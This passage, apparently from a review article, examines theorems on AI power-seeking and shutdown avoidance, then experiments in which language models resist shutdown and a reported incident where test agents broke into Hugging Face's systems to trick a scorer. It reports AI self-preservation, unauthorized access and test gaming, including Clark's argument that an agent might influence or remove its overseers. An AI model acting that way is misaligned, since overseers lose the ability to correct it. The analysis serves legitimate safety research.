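*Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It is a serious problem for using the 2021 theorem to guess a trained network's goal. With ten alternatives to shutdown, shutdown is best in only one of every 11 arrangements counted. But if training is 20 times as likely to produce a goal that ranks shutdown first as one that ranks any particular alternative first, the probability that shutdown is best is 20/30, or 2/3.

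A factor of 20 is tiny compared with the differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude that Mingard and colleagues found between functions that fit the same data. We don't know whether goals differ as much, but training's bias could outweigh a ten-to-one majority of power-seeking goals. It could also make power-seeking goals even more common than the count suggests. Some philosophical work sets the question aside. *Instrumental Convergence?*, for example, calls it a fair concern that training an agent for a task may make it want to do that task, but assumes randomly sampled desires to examine the rest of the argument.

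The 2021 theorem also assumes that an agent's goal can be changed without affecting its competence. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a separate "goal slot" that would allow this, because machinery that can serve any goal takes a lot of resources and specialized machinery usually works better. One commenter answered that people have no neat goal slot either, but some changes to a human brain would make the person coherently pursue different goals. That possibility seems enough to make the theorem relevant to some trained agents, though it doesn't make every goal in the orbit equally likely.

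The 2022 theorem is less vulnerable because it can treat a whole training run, including its inductive bias, as the decision-making procedure. If changing the rewards redirects the trained policy in the required way, the conclusion about most reward functions holds whatever the bias is.

Addition can illustrate this kind of count too. Suppose we keep the 992 training problems but shuffle their answers. Networks can memorize randomly labelled data, and they then generalize poorly, so for almost every shuffle, training would produce a network that can't add. This is true of most settings of the parameter and takes full account of inductive bias, but we can't infer anything from it about a network trained on the correct sums, which is the one people want. Similarly, in the stopping game, what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the one the designer picks, and evidence about how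 networks generalize doesn't settle whether it does. Turner's phrase "irrelevant counting arguments" therefore fits the 2021 paper better than the 2022 one.

The success of trained networks is also less reassuring than the addition example suggests. The new sums are the same kind of problem as the training sums, but an agent's first real chance to prevent its own shutdown may be unlike anything in its training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger policies would have fitted the new data as well. In this experiment, inductive bias led to the intended goal only after the training data distinguished it from the obvious alternative.

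Turner limited his claim in the memo to language models trained mostly by prediction, with light reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on varied tasks and rewarding it for outcomes until it learns to pursue them in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea and said that training for agency might well produce it.

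## Later attempts to reach trained and realistic agents

Turner and colleagues left it to later researchers to extend their results from optimal policies to learned ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, and that its goal is not a random draw from all possible rewards. Instead, they treat the goal as a random draw from only those that fit the agent's training.

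### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. They model the goal as a reward function, which can differ from the one the developers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions optimal in every state it visited during training. For the agent that learned to go right in the coin game, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

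Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in a small building. It starts in a hall, can go to a bin or a bench, and stays at whichever it chooses. The trained robot goes to the bin. So a reward function belongs to the set if it rewards the bin at least as much as the bench, whatever reward it gives to places the robot has never seen.

Someone then puts the robot in the lobby of a new building, and it cannot return to the old one. It can press its off switch, or go to the kitchen, the library or the garden and stay there. In the model, the robot gets the reward for being off only once, when it enters that state. At γ = 0.9, a reward of r in a room is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r, while a reward of r for being off is worth r.

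Suppose the four places have rewards of 40, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If being off has a reward of 40, the best room is worth only 30, so the robot switches itself off. If a room has a reward of 40, that room is worth 400, so the robot goes there. Being off has the reward of 40 in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18.

The general theorem uses *recurrent states*, which are states that some policy can return to forever with certainty. Let n be the number of recurrent states within reach of the new situation that the agent can visit more than once in total, after discounting. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In the example n is 3, which gives 3/4. The proof runs as follows:

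1. Suppose that shutdown is optimal for some compatible goal. An agent that keeps returning to a room collects the room's reward more than once, so being off must have a higher reward than the room.
2. Exchange the two rewards. The room now has the higher reward and pays it more than once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. The exchange affects only unseen states, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did.
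4. Each of the n rooms gives a different exchange. The conclusion then follows from the theorem that Turner and Tadepalli proved about retargetable decision-makers.

A higher discount rate γ, which makes the robot more patient, can increase n. If the garden takes three steps to reach, the robot's discounted visits to it add up to γ²/(1 − γ). This sum is above 1 only when γ is above about 0.62, so n increases from 2 to 3 as γ passes that value.

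### How much depends on the model of shutdown

The share of n/(n + 1) is a minimum. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the robot presses the switch only when the reward for being off is at least ten times that of the best room, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000. If the robot collected the reward for being off at every step, as in the 2021 theorem, the probability would be 1 in 4.

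So the near-unanimity comes from the assumption that rewards stop at shutdown. This makes sense for an agent rewarded for its own activity, but less so for a robot whose reward depends on the building being clean, because the building can stay clean after the robot is off.

Krakovna and Kramar also make the important assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4. The best room is then worth at most −10, and being off is worth at least −4, so the robot switches itself off in all 24 arrangements. Adding 5 to every reward gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the robot never switches itself off. Developers often penalize an agent for every step to make it faster, so a learned goal with negative rewards is plausible.

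Step 3 of the proof needs a condition that the paper doesn't list. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to its training states, but they don't assume that it couldn't have reached the new situation from those states. Suppose the hall had a door to the lobby that the trained robot never used. The lobby has a reward of 0, and the bin has a reward of 10, so that staying at the bin is worth 100.

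An agent that passes up a chance to gain options gives some evidence about its goals. If being off has the reward of 40, going through the door is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, and the bin is better. If the kitchen has the reward of 40, the door is worth 360, and a robot with that goal would have used it in training, which this robot didn't do. With the other rewards fixed, only six of the 24 arrangements fit the robot's behaviour, and a robot with any of those six would favour shutdown.

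The problem disappears if the new situation is completely cut off from training, like separate levels of a game. But then training doesn't limit the four new rewards or influence the choice in the lobby, so the count is the same as for an untrained robot.

A real network would probably carry over some of what it learned in training. If the robot has learned to seek out bins and the library has one, it will go to the library and leave the off switch alone. It would avoid shutdown because of what it learned, which the theorem does not account for.

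### The dispute about particular agents

The words "probable" and "predictive" in the title come from an essay by Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the 2021 paper. A notion of an AI's objective is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have such an objective. It is *predictive* if knowing about the objective helps predict what the system will do in new situations.

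In a LessWrong discussion, Turner accepted that power-seeking is predictive given Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, but denied that it is probable, because he thought the assumptions were already known to be poor approximations of trained networks. He cited a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

The training-compatible set allows any goal in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and most of these goals favour neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner had predicted that the network would tend to go to the corner and search for cheese more strongly once there, and it roughly did. This result would have been extremely unlikely if the goal had been drawn uniformly from the compatible set.

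Krakovna replied that she didn't need to predict where the mouse would go, because one might expect an agent to avoid shutdown without knowing which goal it will pursue in a new situation. She also thought that the motivations Turner described were compatible goals in a broad sense, and that an agent with them would show some power-seeking tendencies. That may well be true, but the reason would be that power is useful for the goals networks tend to learn. The theorem instead relies on a uniform draw, and the maze network is evidence against one.

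Another commenter thought Turner was asking for too much, because a policy can be optimal for some reward function without representing it, just as a moving object obeys conservation of momentum even if it is labelled with the wrong number. Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour after the fact, but that this doesn't help predict the behaviour. Krakovna had intended the result for standard reinforcement learning and made no claim about language models.

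In a separate exchange on the same question, Jannes Elstner and a critic agreed that Turner's theorems don't show that any particular agent is likely to seek power. The critic thought at first that Krakovna and Kramar's work applied more directly to particular agents, and Elstner considered it an improvement that their reward function isn't chosen at random.

This is an improvement because the designer has already chosen a reward function by the time the cleaning robot reaches the lobby, so the random draw covers only what that choice left undetermined. She can't determine the rest by choosing more carefully among rewards for states that never come up in training.

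The critic became more doubtful after rereading the proof, for two reasons. First, the proof assumes a single way of being off and many places to go. If there were instead 1,000 off settings and three other places, and one place had a far higher reward than all the others, that place would be an off setting in 1,000 of 1,003 cases. Second, a uniform draw leaves out inductive bias.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

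The philosopher Dmitri Gallow does not consider training in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely if she is rational. He gives each *world*, meaning a complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. He assumes that these numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it.

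Gallow counts Sia's own choices as part of a world, so two different actions never lead to the same world. He thinks this is realistic. If Sia mainly wants to calculate digits of π, she may object to interrupting the calculation to disempower humanity, and a model should allow for that.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off decision between two, however dangerous one of them is. With three or more actions, Gallow finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance.

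Suppose the numbers for the worlds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An action that leads to world i with probability pᵢ then has an expected value with standard deviation

σ√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ if the outcome is certain, about 0.71σ for a coin flip between two worlds, and 0.5σ for an even lottery over four. A larger standard deviation makes an action more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia must choose among these three actions, she picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, the same figures as in Gallow's illustration.

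The bias can't get very large. No action can be best more than half the time, since any alternative beats it half the time. When there are n actions, each is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% when there are three. Gallow also doubts that this bias favours the aims on Bostrom's list, because Sia may find it hard to foresee what she would do with better technology or a better mind, and a plan to eliminate humans could depend on how they respond.

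The second bias he describes is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between a and b tomorrow, and she can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she prefers, and if she changes them, she gets a third world. With identically distributed numbers, keeping them is better with probability 2/3.

The third bias is toward actions that allow more choices later. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes and no uncertainty, only one of ten possible plans takes the first prize, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This probability is the same whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day while anticipating her later choices.

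A probability of 9/10 is high, and it closely matches the results about keeping options open. Gallow questions whether more choices mean survival or power. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, 10 of the 11 possible plans begin with playing. If each plan is equally likely, Sia will probably risk her life, because playing is the only way to get further choices.

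The example separates having options from staying alive by leaving an agent that survives with no further decisions to make. Outside a game like this, an agent that has taken the safe option usually still has many decisions ahead of it.

Gallow also points out that a bias toward a choice doesn't make the choice likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion may be more inclined to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

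A commenter on an earlier version objected that instrumental convergence is about whether most of the best plans *begin* the same way, for example by improving technology, and that comparing two plans at a time doesn't address this. In one illustration, a dial starts at 0 and Sia has four steps. In the first, she can turn the dial one notch up, turn it one notch down or fit a larger handle. In each of the other three, she turns the dial up or down, by five notches if she has fitted the handle and by one if she hasn't.

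Each first move leads to eight of the 24 possible histories. If Sia's desires assign an independent number to every history, she fits the handle with probability 1/3, so there is no bias. But if she cares only about how high the dial ends up, or only about how low, she always fits the handle, because it lets her move the dial 15 notches instead of four.

Several readers of the earlier version thought an agent should value similar worlds similarly, which Gallow's independence condition rules out. The dial supports their view. An agent whose desires follow no pattern has little general use for a tool that gets it more of something, and people are unlikely to build such an agent on purpose.

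### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and that they assume a lot about its environment. He replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which each path of choices and chance events ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximizes the expected utility of the outcome, and there are no rewards along the way to discount.

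Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes a utility function's probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities to be independent. He counts a goal as convergent only if his conclusion holds for every distribution that meets these conditions.

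At any point in the tree, each strategy gives the agent a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider" in four ways.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if its lotteries | In a choice between X and Y, a random agent is |
|---|---|
| Include all of Y's and some others | More likely to choose X |
| Extend beyond Y's in every direction | Certain to choose X |
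| Include a relabelled copy of Y's and some others | At least as likely to choose X |
| Extend beyond a relabelled copy of Y's in every direction | More likely to choose X |

"Relabelled" means that one permutation of the outcomes turns Y's lotteries into a subset of X's, as in Turner's proofs. In the third row, more power need not make a choice more likely. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). X contains a relabelled copy of Y and an additional lottery, but the agent chooses Y whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is half the time.

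The second row has the strongest conclusion. Suppose Y is an even lottery over three outcomes, while at X the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes chooses X, and would accept some risk to reach it. For example, if the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0.625, so the agent would accept up to a 20% risk of getting its worst outcome instead of X.

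Tarsney thinks some familiar instrumental goals are special cases. He supposes that a living agent that does nothing faces roughly the same lottery as it would if it were dead, so survival never takes away a lottery and usually adds some. Free information never takes one away either, because the agent can ignore it. Money and energy may extend the range of lotteries in every direction, though he admits that this idealizes them quite a bit.

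This argument doesn't work in Gallow's model. If a world includes everything Sia does, a world where she is alive and idle differs from one where she is dead, and she may care about the difference. Neither choice then includes the other's lotteries. The two philosophers therefore reach different conclusions partly because they count outcomes differently, which also decided the result in the lamp example.

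Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions. If agents can be strongly enough averse to seeking power, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But he suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than a desire for it, so the weaker kinds of convergence could still hold.

### Choices that power doesn't rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be that none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal. His proof compares two abilities. If there are ten outcomes, for example, the first ability lets the agent rule out one outcome and get an even lottery over the other nine. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

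An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one gets a value of 1 from the first ability, crossing out the bad outcome, but only 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes just one outcome gets 1/9 from the first ability and 3/12 from the second. Which ability a random agent is likely to choose depends on how common these two types are, and we can't infer that from not knowing the agent's goals. Turner's POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has picked a distribution over goals.

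The problem mostly goes away near *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power has the highest possible value for every goal. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent may make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it.

Suppose an agent's utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and without absolute power it is equally likely to get any outcome, so its expected utility is 0.5. It would attempt to gain absolute power even if it had up to a 50% chance of failing and getting its worst outcome. If its expected utility without absolute power were 0.95, it would accept at most a 5% chance of failure.

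Tarsney concludes that his results are most informative about AI agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If future agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and power has drawbacks, knowing that power is a convergent goal may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

This limit is sensible, but it makes much of the prediction depend on a separate question about capabilities. The agent's goal also matters, because an agent satisfied with how things are has little to gain from seeking power.

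One agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without others losing any. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the proof to others.

### An argument without random goals

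In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid using distributions over goals. Clark assumes that an agent already has a goal, needs time to achieve it and knows that people can override the agent. If an override would hinder the goal more than help it, the agent has some reason to make one less likely.

For example, suppose a project is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 10% chance that people will stop it early, in which case it is worth only 50. Its expected value is 95, so preventing the override is worth 5. This conclusion holds only if the agent has what Clark calls a *settled* goal, meaning it believes that an override would neither teach it anything about what it should be doing nor correct its mistakes.

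Suppose the agent instead expects people to step in only when it has made a mistake that would reduce the project's value to 20. The expected value is still 95 with the override but only 92 without it, so the agent now has a reason to keep the override.

Clark also argues that caring about human welfare isn't enough to make an agent accept oversight. Such an agent wouldn't want to destroy humanity, but it might still try to influence or capture the few people who can override it. If 100 people in a population of 10 billion can override the agent, their welfare is one part in 100 million of the total, so harming them barely matters under a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. The argument assumes that the harm stays with those 100 people and that the agent sees no value in their corrections.

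An incentive of this kind doesn't determine what the agent will do. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them, depending on the downsides of each option. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict behavior. The argument also avoids treating the agent's goal as a random draw by assuming that the goal is settled, which takes for granted most of what one would want to know about a trained agent.

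### How each agent comes by its goal

| Result | Source of the goal |
|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar | Training limits it in familiar states, and a uniform draw settles the rest |
| Gallow | A random sample that values every world independently |
| Tarsney | A random draw that treats all outcomes alike |
| Clark | Unspecified, but the agent already treats it as settled |

Thorstad observes that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem builds on Turner's 2021 model, and it also counts arrangements of rewards. It is the only one of the four to give training a formal role. It assumes that training picks uniformly at random among the reward functions consistent with the agent's behavior in training. Experiments can test this assumption, and results from the maze network already suggest that it is wrong for at least one system.

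Tarsney uses randomness to represent our ignorance of AI agents' goals. He doesn't argue that the goals of real agents will be anything like random, and he allows that they might turn out to be predictably averse to power or well aligned with human values. Evidence about the goals that training produces should therefore replace his distribution. Gallow likewise grants for the sake of argument that desires are randomly sampled, and he recommends experiments to find out what desires AI systems will have, if any.

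Clark's argument does not depend on a distribution, but it assumes that agents see no value in correction. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether AI systems are as confident in their own competence as the argument requires.

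## What tests of trained models show

A trained model that resists shutdown is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but it may be doing so for reasons that have little to do with the theorems. For example, it could be imitating stories about AI or following an instruction to finish its work. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to vary a factor that matters in the theorems.

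The most obvious explanation for a model's resistance to shutdown is that shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal. If that is the only reason, the model should accept shutdown when shutdown serves the goal. If it resists in both cases, the resistance must have some other cause.

An experimenter could also vary how many options a shutdown removes. The agent should not yet know which options it will need, because options irrelevant to a known goal don't change an optimal agent's choice. Suppose an agent will learn tomorrow which of ten reports to write, each equally likely, and a shutdown today would make k of them impossible. On average, the agent would lose k/10 of a report's value, so it should give up more to prevent a shutdown that rules out nine reports than one that rules out two.

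Tests could also usefully vary the amount of reinforcement learning. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about machines that refuse to be switched off, so if a model resists shutdown before any reinforcement learning, that suggests it is imitating this text. Turner and Tadepalli's argument suggests that the tendency to resist should grow as training makes agents easier to direct toward different outcomes. None of the language-model studies below varies all three factors.

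### Gridworlds and a maze

In 2022, Edouard Harris measured POWER in *gridworlds*, simple environments in which agents move between squares. Gladstone AI, where he worked, released the software as POWERplay.

To calculate POWER by hand in a simple case, suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring square, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and only the next step matters. The agent's POWER is 3/4 in a corner, where it has three choices, and 5/6 in the middle of the grid, where it has five. For a very patient agent the difference almost disappears, because it can reach every square from anywhere.

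Harris was mainly interested in several agents sharing a grid. He found that agents whose final goals didn't conflict still tended, on average, to compete over instrumentally valuable states. The effect became stronger when he forbade the agents from occupying the same square. Under this rule, another agent standing next to the middle square in the example above takes away one of the five choices and lowers POWER from 5/6 to 4/5, whatever either agent wants.

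He called his results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, which seems too strong because no network had to learn a goal. The measurements show what the definition of POWER implies in environments that are hard to analyse on paper, including how more options for one agent can mean fewer for another, a question the 2021 paper left open. Clark cites POWERplay alongside the theorems and still considers it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

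The maze-solving network that Turner and Krakovna argued about is a trained policy. Turner's group found that it had several goals that become active in different contexts, as they had expected. They could also redirect the network without retraining it. Changing a single internal value halfway through the network often sent the mouse to a location they had picked, and subtracting a pattern associated with cheese made the mouse ignore the cheese.

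These interventions are evidence that something like a goal can change in a trained network while the network keeps its ability to navigate. Belrose and Pope had doubted that this would be common. The redirection didn't always work, and the maze had no shutdown state. The study therefore supports one assumption behind the theorems, but it didn't test whether most redirected networks would keep their options open.

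### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported the best-known experiment on language models. Its researchers gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarizes tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instructions added that it should allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and 2% when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

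Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action let the shutdown go ahead.

| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
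| Allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after you submit the answers | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because trying to save work or submit early also counted as non-compliance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with the last three versions.

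The researchers also read Gemini's reasoning. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, it included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Fewer runs with a warning were non-compliant, and 89% of those included such speculation. The researchers concluded that the model was trying to do what the user wanted but had misjudged what that was. They thought such misjudgments could still cause accidents, and that their results did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

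A participant in a one-week project organized by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of this on o4-mini with 100 runs per condition. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own larger sample. With DeepMind's instructions, it never resisted, although zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that an AI is following the logic of instrumental convergence if it sees that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task and acts on this. The commenter argued that an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might be useful. One of the researchers answered that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, which depends on the task the user has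 set. He was much more worried about a model with a lasting goal of its own, because a sentence in the instructions wouldn't override it. The commenter replied that the distinction matters less than it seems, since a model that rediscovers the value of survival in every new task would behave in much the same way.

The commenter is right that Gemini behaved like an agent with a purely instrumental interest in staying on. It resisted when shutdown would have blocked its task and complied when the task was already done. This is evidence against Gemini having survival as a final goal, but the theorems never assumed that goal. A model that follows instructions but sometimes misreads them would produce the same results. Another commenter suggested training a goal into the model instead of stating it in the instructions. The DeepMind team expected this to strengthen resistance but didn't try it.

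Thorstad adds that Palisade's task posed no risk of harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. He thinks this is far too little evidence to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

### Interrupting software work

A sudden shutdown message during a math quiz is odd, and a model may treat it as a puzzle. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of ordinary software work and asked a model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

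One study tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks; 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of sessions between real developers and AI agents; and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The researchers also ran both sets of benchmark tasks without the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files the agent read. The Terminal-Bench 2 results show why a refusal to stop is hard to interpret.

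| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

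Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the real requests to stop when it couldn't verify them, but it also ignored nearly all the fake ones. Once it could check, it always stopped. This looks like caution about where instructions come from rather than a wish to keep running. Suspicion was also the most common stated reason for not stopping on Terminal-Bench 2, appearing in 38.6% of non-compliant responses. Most of those came from Qwen, which seldom used the check.

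Suspicion doesn't explain all of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses, the model wrote that the task came first. In another 18.5%, it wrote that it would stop but chose the action for postponing, which may just be a mistake about the interface. The rate of deliberate resistance on SWE-chat is therefore probably below 1.4%.

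The position of the request gives a hint about what the models were responding to. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the beginning of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where models also said more often that they were nearly finished. Being close to success gives an agent that wants to complete one particular task a reason to resist more, but it gives no obvious reason to an agent trying to keep as many options as possible for later work. But on Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% as it became less suspicious, and SWE-chat showed no clear trend.

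One of the study's advantages over Palisade's is that other AI models, when asked to guess whether a transcript was a test, rated the SWE-chat tests about as test-like as real use. But each test recorded only a model's reply, with its commands blocked, so it couldn't show a model working to prevent a shutdown over a long period. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. Like DeepMind, they tested only goals given in the model's instructions.

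### Adding reinforcement learning to one model

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether training with reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios, to compare models trained with different kinds of reinforcement. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, copying oneself, hacking, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. In one, an AI managing a delayed project has to report to a boss who may replace it.

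Finished models differ in size, data and much else besides reinforcement learning, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by running the benchmark on 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the instrumental behaviour being tested.

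| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall. The fall is clearer than the rise. Between the end of imitation training and the final version, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and three started to. The abstract and main text give slightly different p-values for the drop in scores, but all are below 0.05. Most of the rise happened during preference training, before this kind of reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is well above the measurements on either side of it, which were 34.2% and 38.2%. A second AI judge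 agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at that step, little better than chance.

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% in the final version. The researchers didn't test the stages in between.

These results are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. They are weaker evidence about agents trained on long tasks in which resources, access or continued operation would help earn reward. A program that checks answers to math problems gives a model no extra reward for staying switched on. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a fictional situation, and a model could learn to write less about instrumental plans without becoming less inclined to follow them. If training made the final model's reasoning longer, the limit of 1,024 tokens per response might have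 hidden part of it from the judge.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to find ways to exploit software, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were sharing messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

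Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. In his summary of the investigation (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, lists searching for specific solutions and obtaining shared infrastructure or login details as less common reasons. He reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

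This is a much better example of real-world power-seeking than a model that keeps answering math problems. The agents acquired unauthorized access because it was useful for something else. Agents with many different tasks also pursued the same intermediate aim, which sounds like instrumental convergence.

But the agents had similar final goals. Each was trying to pass the same test under what it believed were the same rules, so their shared interest in the scorer is unsurprising. They also read one another's messages and assigned one another work. The 700 participants are therefore nothing like 700 independent draws from a space of goals, and the incident provides little evidence about how agents would have behaved under most goals.

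The agents didn't always protect their own runs, either. Some deliberately ended a run, or risked failing their own task, to get information for the group. An agent that already expected the scorer to disqualify it had little to lose by doing this. The behavior is also consistent with an instrumental interest in survival, since an agent with that interest should end its run when doing so serves its purpose better than continuing. However, nobody set up the situation to test this.

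OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR's account of the motives is limited because it depends on reasoning that the agents wrote down, and because there was so much text that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

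### Competing explanations

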